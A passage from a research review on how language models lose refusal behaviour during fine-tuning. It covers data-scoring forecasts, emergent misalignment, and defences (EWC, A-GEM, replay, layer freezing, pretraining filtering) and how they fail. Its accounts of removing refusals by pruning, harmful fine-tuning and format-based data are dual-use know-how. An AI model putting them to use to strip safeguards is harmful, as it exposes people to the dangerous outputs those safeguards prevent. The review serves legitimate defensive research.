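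With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher does not describe. LoRA training on dialogues or mathematics also left Llama's harmfulness almost unchanged, which contradicts their statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

The score cannot yet forecast safety loss because d is known only after training, when a developer could simply test the model on harmful requests. A forecast would require estimating d from the first gradients or a short trial run, and nobody has shown how well the score would work with that estimate.

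### Sharp or flat safety geometry

The theory requires the safety-tuned model to have large Fisher eigenvalues for refusals, whereas Guo and colleagues found that extra safety tuning reduced the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold. Both can be true because how concentrated eigenvalues are doesn't depend on their overall size. For example, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1 are as concentrated as 1, 0.01 and 0.01.

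The fourth-power law predicts that such flattening gives little protection. Harm is proportional to the eigenvalue, so if the eigenvalue is reduced a hundredfold, a given amount of harm takes only 3.2 times as long to occur (the fourth root of 100). With direct overlap, it would take ten times as long. Guo and colleagues' flattened Llama model still lost most of its refusals after 100 harmless examples, though this could have many causes.

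Both studies computed the Fisher information on fixed safe answers, so the earlier caution about confident refusals applies to both. Springer and colleagues also assume an ideal starting model, which adds another problem. If that model always refuses harmful requests, it gives compliance zero probability. Its Fisher information then measures only how easily it switches between wordings of a refusal, which has little to do with safety.

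### Scoring individual examples

Other forecasts start from the training data. By the straight-line approximation described earlier, a harmless example should do more damage the more its gradient resembles those on harmful answers. He and colleagues therefore scored each example by its gradient's similarity to the average gradient on harmful answers, minus its similarity to the average gradient on refusals. They tested the score by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time, with these attack success rates:

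| Data | Random examples (%) | High scores (%) | Low scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.0 | 66.5 | 3.8 |
| Dolly | 8.2 | 53.3 | 17.5 |
| School mathematics | 41.0 | 53.4 | 19.4 |

High-scoring examples did the most damage in all three datasets, but on Dolly even low-scoring examples did more damage than random ones. Comparing the examples' gradients only with those of harmful answers failed, because on Alpaca the least similar examples did about as much damage as the most similar (53 against 47 per cent).

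A second score compared activations instead of gradients. Fine-tuning on its highest-scoring examples gave a rate of 71.0 per cent for Alpaca and 31.8 per cent for Dolly. For school mathematics, the ranking was backwards, and high-scoring examples gave a lower rate (18.3 per cent) than low-scoring ones (47.3 per cent). Similar activations do not imply similar weight updates, as He and colleagues point out.

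Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, made activation scores more reliable by choosing the layer carefully. They scaled the weights of one layer at a time by 10 or 20 per cent and chose the layer where this changed the number of refusals most, which was layer 13 in two Llama 3 models and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. They then scored each example by comparing its activation at that layer with the averages for harmful answers and for refusals. On one safety benchmark, Llama 3.1's attack success rate was 39.0 per cent after training on 1,000 high-scoring Alpaca examples, compared with 18.5 per cent for random ones. Examples chosen by He and colleagues' gradient score gave 12.5 per cent, so that score was worse than random selection at finding examples that weaken safety. *DataShield* uses a related method, which measures how far examples shift activations along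 a direction associated with compliance, and reports better results than Li, Li and colleagues' method in most settings.

These tests mostly compare the extremes of a ranking, but a developer also needs forecasts for ordinary data in the middle. To test the whole range, Wang and colleagues scored each example by how far one gradient step on it would move the weights along the harmful direction, minus how far it would move them along a similar direction from safety training. They divided each dataset's ranking into five bands, fine-tuned a separate model on 1,000 examples from each, and checked whether the attack success rate fell steadily from the highest band to the lowest. The table covers three models and two datasets. Their own score has 12 tests instead of 6 because they tested two versions of it.

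| Score | Average gap between highest and lowest bands (points) | Tests with all five bands in order |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' update score | 49.9 | 10 of 12 |
| Reward model that rates the text's safety | 43.8 | 1 of 6 |
| Li and colleagues' layer-aware score | 33.8 | 0 of 6 |
| He and colleagues' gradient score | 6.7 | 1 of 6 |
| Score for examples with unusual gradients | 6.5 | 0 of 6 |
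| He and colleagues' activation score | 0.6 | 0 of 6 |

Five randomly ordered bands would be in the correct order in about one test in 120, so getting the order right in ten of twelve tests is strong evidence that the update score ranks examples well. Rankings from one model also put the bands in the right order for another, both between Llama and Qwen and from a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to versions with 14 and 32 billion. The scores from He and colleagues did much worse here than in their own tests, which suggests that such scores can depend heavily on the model or the set-up.

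The update score requires two additional training runs, one on harmful and one on safe behaviour, to define the directions. Wang and colleagues also computed it at a model state they chose because small changes there strongly affected safety. In one test, using a less sensitive state reduced the gap from 69 to 37 points, so a developer would need to find a suitable state before making a forecast.

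The reward model, whose only input is the text, separated the extremes almost as well as the update score did. At least some data that passes as harmless must therefore contain visible signs of risk, even if the reward model cannot rank the middle of the range.

### Filtering whole datasets

The main practical use of such scores is to remove risky examples. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested this on Tulu 3, a post-training dataset with 939,343 examples. They scored each example by comparing its gradient with gradients on unsafe responses. To reduce computation, they used only the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight high-end processors. They then removed the highest-scoring fifth of the data and fine-tuned three larger models on the rest.

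The table gives attack success rates when an optimised string of characters followed each harmful request, which makes the test harder than plain requests.

| Model | All data (%) | A language model removed a fifth (%) | Gradient score removed a fifth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

Performance on most general benchmarks hardly changed. The reported improvement of "up to 22%" is relative, and the largest absolute reduction is about 11 percentage points. Gradient filtering clearly worked better than asking a language model to rate the text, but most of the vulnerability remained.

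This contrasts with the reward model's success in Wang and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that they trained each model on a single band of 1,000 examples, which makes differences between bands easy to see. Reddy and colleagues still trained their models on about 750,000 examples after filtering, and many moderately risky ones would have remained. The two studies also used different models to rate the text.

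Li and colleagues found smaller benefits when they filtered programming and medical datasets. Compared with random selection, their method lowered attack success by 4 to 6 points for programming and 0.5 to 5 points for medicine, with almost no effect on task performance. For mathematics, two Llama models improved by less than 1 point. A score can therefore identify unusually damaging examples in a general dataset but make little difference in a specialised one, where the examples may be more alike.

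Filtering by gradient conflict alone cannot guarantee safety either, since Guo and colleagues' low-conflict examples still broke refusals.

### The format of the data

He et al. noticed that many high-scoring examples were lists or mathematics, so they tested format directly. Fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 13.0 per cent, compared with 39.4 per cent for list questions and 56.3 per cent for mathematics. Rewriting ordinary answers as lists, without changing the questions, gave 55.5 per cent. They suggest that such data may teach a model to open its responses with something other than a refusal, which fits the evidence that safety tuning acts mainly on the first few tokens.

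By contrast, the examples that Reddy and colleagues removed from Tulu 3 more often contained failed program runs, simple coding tasks, or arithmetic word problems. The researchers suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general habit of complying immediately, but they call these patterns suggestive and did not test them separately.

The uniformity of the fine-tuning data may matter as well as its format. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, sorted Alpaca into 20 groups of similar questions. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a group containing list questions gave a harmfulness score of 56.3 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the 100 examples that most resembled harmful data. They conclude that similarity within the training set causes the damage, because the model overfits to a narrow kind of text. But their test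 does not separate the effect of similarity from the effect of lists. A better test would use equally uniform groups of other kinds of text, such as translations and short factual answers.

### Similarity between safety data and task data

Hsiung and colleagues' main hypothesis is that refusals are more fragile when the safety-tuning data resembles the later fine-tuning task. Commercial developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own assistants from the Llama-2-7B base model. They trained each one on 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples whose activations were similar to those of the later task, dissimilar to them, or chosen at random. The table shows harmfulness scores after ordinary fine-tuning.

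| Later fine-tuning task | Safety examples | Similar (%) | Random (%) | Dissimilar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| List questions | 5,000 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| List questions | 1,000 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 76.7 |
| Harmful answers | 5,000 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 76.3 |

Dissimilar safety data was better in most cases, but by at most 5 points, and slightly worse in one. With 1,000 examples and Alpaca as the later task, random safety data did worst, which a simple effect of similarity can't explain. The paper's headline difference of 10.33 points matches a run on Alpaca that also mixed safety examples into the later fine-tuning data as a defence.

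The amount of safety data made more difference than its similarity to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmfulness score was 55.3 per cent with no safety data and 32.3 per cent with all 7,700 safety examples. A fine-tuning service could use similarity to choose between otherwise comparable models, but the evidence does not support rejecting useful safety data for resembling the customer's task.

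### Forecasting emergent misalignment

Gradient similarity can also link bad training examples to harm in unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and compared their gradients with those of a model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The probability that a random insecure example scored higher on this similarity than a random secure one was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model, where chance is 0.5.

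These results connect the training data to the later behaviour, but they are not forecasts, because Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients in models that had already become misaligned and compared them with harmful answers those models had already given. They also found that gradient comparisons for one model's responses did not always hold for another's.

The format of training examples, as well as their content, affects how far misalignment spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that converting advice-seeking examples into a coding format, or the reverse, substantially reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same. Its experiments also cast doubt on the existence of a single misalignment direction. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code made a copy trained on bad medical advice *more* misaligned, while removing the medical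 model's own direction made it less misaligned. Forecasts that project data onto a fixed direction, such as those using persona vectors, may therefore need checking on each new kind of data.

Fine-tuning a model on good answers can still cause broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even the most upvoted answers made the models broadly less aligned, though the most downvoted ones had a larger effect. A developer who screened the data only for answer quality would have missed this risk.

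The same researchers tried to forecast which test questions would get worse answers after LoRA fine-tuning. They recorded the activations for each question before training, measured their squared projections onto 150 random directions, and used these to fit a linear model predicting the alignment scores after training. The model explained 22 to 52 per cent of the variance in scores on questions left out of the fitting. Its typical error was 3 to 7.5 points (about 12 to 31 per cent) lower than that from predicting the average score for every question.

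This method needs scores from a fine-tuned model to fit the predictor. A developer could use it to estimate results on untested questions after a training run, but not to predict in advance which dataset will do the most harm. The earlier activations alone don't determine the result, since the same starting model went wrong on different questions after training on different datasets.

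## Intervention experiments: can safety tuning be made to last?

If a forecast could find the weights that refusals depend on, a developer could protect those weights and let training change the rest. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea on Llama-2 chat models in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They used a gradient-importance score to estimate how much each weight mattered to refusals, then excluded weights that mattered just as much to general ability. Removing the remaining weights, about 3 per cent of the total, raised the models' compliance with harmful requests from 0 to over 90 per cent. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent originally.

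Wei and colleagues then froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the 7B model on a few harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows attack success rates.

| Weights frozen (%) | After 10 examples (%) | After 50 examples (%) | After 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19 | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48 | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67 | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing reduced the damage from 10 examples but made almost no difference after 100, even with two-thirds of the model frozen. The attack success rates are much higher than the 13 per cent that He and colleagues found for the same model after 100 random Alpaca examples. Wei and colleagues counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, which may explain some of the gap. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns that studies in this field use different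 judges and settings, and often run each experiment only once, so comparisons are more reliable within a study than between studies.

Freezing is a strong test because the protected weights keep exactly the values that safety tuning gave them, so if refusals disappear anyway, changes to other weights must be responsible. In the toy network, training can still lower the output from 6 to 0 with w held at 2, by lowering a from 3 to 0. A weight can therefore be necessary for refusals even though freezing it doesn't preserve them. The experiment has no control that freezes the same number of random weights, so the small benefit after 10 examples may come from training fewer weights.

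### Penalties weighted by Fisher information

A softer form of protection lets every weight move but makes some movements costly. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several such methods, most of which come from research on how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They gave Llama-2-7B safety tuning and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data, using one of these defences:

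- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds the Fisher-weighted penalty described in the theory section, with the Fisher information computed on safety data.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the final activations on the customer's data.
- A-GEM removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with stored safety examples.
- DER replays stored safety examples during training.
- MagMax merges the models after training. For each weight, it keeps the larger of the changes from the base model.

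The table gives the attack success rate first, then the score on the customer's task.

| Method | Mathematics (%) | Sentiment (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
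| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

EWC, the only defence in the table that relies on Fisher scores, was among the weakest. It left most of the damage in place on mathematics, and on code it protected refusals but cut the task score by more than half. The penalty seems to have been too weak for mathematics and too strong for code.

Part of the problem may be that the penalty for changing the weights can be weakest for the most confident refusals, which look the most secure. In the yes-or-no model, an empirical Fisher computed on fixed refusals falls a hundredfold as the probability of refusing rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and the penalty for a given change in the weights falls by the same factor.

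*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) tries to avoid the conflict between safety and learning. It splits each LoRA update into a part that matters to alignment and a part for the task, then applies the Fisher-weighted penalty to the first and a separate penalty to the second. The method depends on separating the two parts, but Ponkshe and colleagues found that the leading directions of safety tuning also carry much useful learning.

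### Projecting updates away from safety directions

Projection changes the direction of an update instead of penalising its size. A-GEM, for example, compares the gradient of the customer's loss with the gradient of the loss on stored refusals (the safety loss). Suppose the two gradients are (3, −1) and (0, 2). A step against the first gradient would raise the second weight and therefore the safety loss. A-GEM removes the conflicting part and leaves (3, 0), so a very small step no longer affects the safety loss.

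In the table above, A-GEM almost eliminated the damage from harmless data with little loss of task performance. It did worse when some of the customer's data was harmful, with attack success rates of 7 to 17 per cent, compared with 77 to 87 per cent without a defence. Alssum and colleagues attribute the weaker result on harmful data to the direct conflict between refusals and harmful answers.

According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), SafeLoRA derives a fixed subspace from the difference in weights between an aligned and an unaligned model. After fine-tuning, it projects an update onto this subspace if the update and its projection are too dissimilar. When the fine-tuning data was partly harmful, attack success rates with SafeLoRA were 24 per cent for mathematics, 36 per cent for code and 72 per cent for sentiment, where it barely helped.

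A-GEM recomputes its safety gradient throughout training, which may explain some of its advantage over SafeLoRA, which uses a fixed projection. Springer and colleagues argue that fixed projections fail as training bends towards sensitive directions. For the same reason, *ASCENT* (2026) periodically recalculates the safety structure it protects. But A-GEM also has direct access to safety examples during training, so comparing it with SafeLoRA does not isolate the effect of recomputing the gradient.

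### Freezing layers

Other researchers have protected whole layers. SPPFT freezes a band of middle layers that help a model distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and its developers found that this largely preserved refusals during ordinary fine-tuning. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such a defence also withstands someone trying to remove refusals who knows which layers are frozen.

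They first looked for layers worth protecting in six models. After a model had lost its refusals, they copied one layer's activations from the original model into the damaged one as it wrote its response. Refusals returned abruptly once the copied layer was deep enough, and this depth was similar across repeated runs. They then froze every layer up to that depth, 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the test.

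Deliberate removal of refusal still left refusal rates near zero in all six models. In Llama, the depth at which copying in the original model's activations restored refusals moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28, above the frozen layers. The first measurement had correctly identified where copying could restore refusal, but training damaged refusal in other layers. Freezing the layer bands published for SPPFT worked no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the network.

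In all six models, freezing did reduce the share of responses that a separate safety classifier rated as unsafe. The drop was clearest in OLMo 2 13B, from 89–95 per cent to 23–63 per cent. Counting only refusals would miss this benefit, because many of the other responses were neither standard refusals nor unsafe answers. Two-thirds of these contained a legal or ethical warning.

Freezing also protected Llama when about 5 per cent of the training data was harmful. The model learned its task and still refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests, but the protection failed when the share of harmful data was higher. A fine-tuning service could therefore use freezing for customers whose data contains a few harmful examples they haven't noticed.

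Restricting the rank of an update has a similar limit, since LoRA preserves refusals through short harmless fine-tuning runs but less well through longer ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues also tried repairing models after fine-tuning by removing the two largest singular directions from the update. This restored refusals in four models after short runs that changed only the attention weights. On Llama, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair, and a detector meant to flag such failures missed most of them.

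### Replaying safety examples

Mixing refusals into the customer's data is the most direct defence against forgetting. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes two versions. SafeInstr mixes safety examples with the task data, while Lisa optimises on the two kinds of data separately. DER also stores the safety-tuned model's logits for each safety example and penalises the squared difference between these and the current logits. This preserves the model's relative scores for all tokens, which a written refusal doesn't record.

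Replay was the most consistent defence in Alssum and colleagues' tests. The replay method DER kept attack success rates below 1 per cent after fine-tuning on harmless data and below 6 per cent when some of the data was harmful. It needed few examples, and cutting the number from 250 to 50 raised the rate on partly harmful mathematics data only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent.

These defences may cause unnecessary refusals. After training on partly harmful data, models with DER refused 9 to 16 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and models with Lisa refused 9 to 24 per cent. Models with no defence refused about 1 per cent, but they also complied with most harmful requests. The comparison would be more informative if it included the safety-tuned model's refusal rate before the customer's training, because replay may have preserved existing unnecessary refusals rather than added new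 ones.

LwF appears to offer a better balance, with unnecessary refusals at 3 per cent or less. But its published attack success rates on the three tasks are identical for harmless and partly harmful data, which suggests a copying error. When Alssum and colleagues doubled the share of harmful data, its attack success rate on mathematics rose to 56 per cent, while DER's stayed at 3.5 per cent.

Replay keeps training the model to refuse, so its success does not show that the original safety tuning became more durable. Replay also requires control over every later training run, which developers lose when they publish the weights.

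### Defences that increase the damage from harmless data

Some defences are designed to counter harmful fine-tuning data, and can fail badly when the data is harmless. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared several of them during fine-tuning on harmless medical and financial data. The model's attack success rate before fine-tuning was 4.5 per cent.

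| Defence | Medical (%) | Finance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 81.0 |
| Vaccine | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| SAP | 21.5 | 73.5 |
| EWC | 9.5 | 78.5 |
| RepNoise | 10.0 | 88.5 |
| Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Vaccine made matters worse on both datasets, SAP on medical data and RepNoise on financial data. EWC helped slightly on both.

According to the paper, Vaccine perturbs the model's embeddings along the gradient of the task loss. Without harmful examples to define the threat, these perturbations push representations towards harmful behaviour. SAP relies on a probe trained on harmful examples. The probe never activates on harmless ones, so SAP's perturbations have no meaningful direction.

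Developers normally apply Vaccine earlier, while training the model to refuse. The explanation suggests that this experiment applied it during the customer's fine-tuning. If so, the result shows the danger of using Vaccine outside its intended setting more than a flaw in the original method. A service that adopted Vaccine as a general safeguard could make the same mistake.

The paper's own method searches for small perturbations that would push the model far from a frozen safe copy, and trains the model to resist them. It also penalizes activation changes in the layers that drift most. On code, the method kept the attack success rate at 2.5 per cent and raised the task score from 0.72 to 0.78. Independent tests are especially important here because the people who introduced the winning method also chose the conditions for its competitors.

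### Whether the form of safety tuning affects how long it lasts

Developers who release open weights can still choose how to teach refusals. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that stock refusals fade easily because they are unusual responses, weakly connected to the request's content. The researchers tested three kinds of refusal in supervised safety tuning: fixed phrases, responses from an existing assistant, and "natural" responses that explain why the request is harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful responses before and after this fine-tuning.

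| Safety responses | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases | 49 → 75 | 24 → 87 | 42 → 80 |
| Existing assistant | 47 → 64 | 18 → 73 | 38 → 69 |
| Natural explanations | 29 → 59 | 11 → 70 | 35 → 61 |

Models trained on natural explanations were the safest both before and after the later training. The evidence that their safety faded more slowly is weaker. Their rate of harmful responses rose by 30 percentage points in Qwen, more than with either alternative, and the rise was the smallest only in Llama. Much of their final advantage came from a safer starting point. The table also shows that including safety data in one stage is not enough. Every model had 1,000 safety examples in its first stage, and all became much more harmful after a second stage with none.

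The researchers also tried to forecast the loss from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the original model. Models whose safety responses had higher perplexity tended to lose more safety, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset. The correlation across all combinations was only 0.28, so perplexity might help a developer choose between similar safety datasets but not compare different models.

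Preference training made models safer at first, but the safety did not last. After DPO, Mistral gave harmful responses to 0.1 per cent of requests, but this rose to 75 per cent after later harmless fine-tuning. When the preference pairs were selected for natural, helpful responses, the final figure was 71 per cent. Vicuna, another assistant, went from 8 to 49 per cent with ordinary pairs. These runs started from different models than the supervised ones and used more safety data, so we can't tell how much the training method itself affected the results. Guo and colleagues also found that safety taught by DPO collapsed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

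Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that safety tuning lasted much better in a different setting. The models used simulated tools, and safety mostly meant acting carefully on legitimate requests, for example by checking a patient's records before changing a dose. Plaut used DPO to train four models first for safety and then for helpfulness. On average, 84 per cent of the safety gain survived. If training only for helpfulness gave a safety score of 1.0 and training only for safety gave 2.0, training for safety and then helpfulness would give 1.84.

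The result shows that safety tuning does not always disappear easily, but several features of the experiment favoured persistence. DPO penalised drift from the safety-trained model during the second stage. Both stages used the same training tasks, and the later data was about acting in the same situations rather than an unrelated subject. Plaut also suggests that careful behaviour may overlap with helpfulness more than refusal does.

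No controlled study seems to have compared safety taught by supervised fine-tuning with safety taught by on-policy reinforcement learning yet. Such a study would use the same starting model and harmful requests, bring both versions to the same refusal rate, and then give them identical further training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) is the closest study of model internals. It compared supervised fine-tuning, training on written safety reasoning, and a form of preference training in three models. The method changed how the models computed refusals, and training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of computation in all three. No method kept refusals from being concentrated in a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and allowing small corrections.

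There is more evidence on how the method used for *later* training affects safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared models before and after training for other skills. Supervised fine-tuning made them substantially more harmful, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards produced no detectable change. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning often changes weights less, although a change could have gone undetected.

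"Deep" safety tuning, which teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, has not solved the problem either. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning cut a Gemma model's refusal rate from 90 to 10 per cent when it was already 100 tokens into a harmful answer. A separate probe that read the model's internal signal of harm still triggered refusals over 99 per cent of the time after 1,000 steps. But the probe protects the model only while the operator keeps it on.

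### Resistance to deliberate removal

Accidental loss of safeguards and deliberate removal need separate tests, because someone who wants to remove safeguards can keep trying until something works. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences that developers can apply before releasing a model. Most try to make harmful training ineffective. Booster, for example, simulates a harmful training step and penalises the progress it makes. The few others try to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability, so that the result is useless.

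All of these defences are designed to resist a limited attack, such as a bounded change in the weights or a few simulated steps, but after release an attacker can exceed those limits. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four models and found that, in all 72 runs, continued training left the defended model more harmful than at release. The average rise was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the count of 72 includes rises of any size. More tellingly, on one model, under the strongest training, all six defended versions ended almost as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging general ability.

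In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a broader set of models. They evaluated 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a knowledge test. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1. Models with 32 and 70 billion weights were no more resistant in preliminary tests.

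Their results also show why accidental and deliberate loss of safety tuning should be scored separately. A defence called CRL reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after deliberate attacks was 0.85 with or without it. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. With careful tuning, Booster protected one model well against a much weaker attack, but it failed against the full-strength version.

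Comparing assistants with their base models roughly measures how much resistance ordinary post-training adds. In the Qwen3 family, assistants were somewhat less harmful than base models after the same attacks (0.76 against 0.84 on average for the 4B models). In the Llama 3 family, assistants were slightly more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied. Post-training therefore adds little resistance at best, and by making a model more capable, it can make the model more dangerous once its safety tuning is removed.

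*Safety Anchor* (2026) attributes such failures to redundancy. Defences that limited how far the weights moved, the direction of the gradient or the change in activations all failed under persistent harmful training, because the model could stay within each limit and still become harmful by another route. Wei and colleagues exposed the same weakness when they froze weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

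Safety tuning teaches a model not to use knowledge that it still has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from acquiring the knowledge by removing documents about biology that could be put to dangerous use before pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights. They flagged documents that contained several terms from a keyword list, and in one version a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents to reduce mistakes. The strictest version removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training and caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

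The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the missing knowledge, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. This is plausibly because a filtered model has to learn the missing facts, while a model that merely withholds an answer only needs to change how it responds. The comparison doesn't cover refusals, because the safeguards added after pretraining were methods for suppressing knowledge and none of the models had ordinary instruction tuning.

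O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. A method that disrupts activations on harmful text gave some complementary protection, but neither defence, nor the two combined, withstood every kind of attack.

Timing also seems to matter. According to *DETER* (2026), intervening earlier generally makes a safeguard more robust to later fine-tuning, and removing unwanted training signals later suppresses them less. Developers can also filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserves more useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that most of the benefit comes early in pretraining. A developer could therefore restore the missing material for trusted users fairly efficiently, while an outsider would still find this expensive.

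Developers already filter the pretraining data of some biological models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and that the public version of ESM3 excludes many viral proteins. Researchers don't know how well Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion, so they can't say how much capability the exclusion removed.

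The durability of filtering is now in dispute. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse. Their retest used a far smaller training budget than O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs, so it casts doubt on the early advantage but doesn't settle whether filtered models resist sustained training for longer than unfiltered ones.
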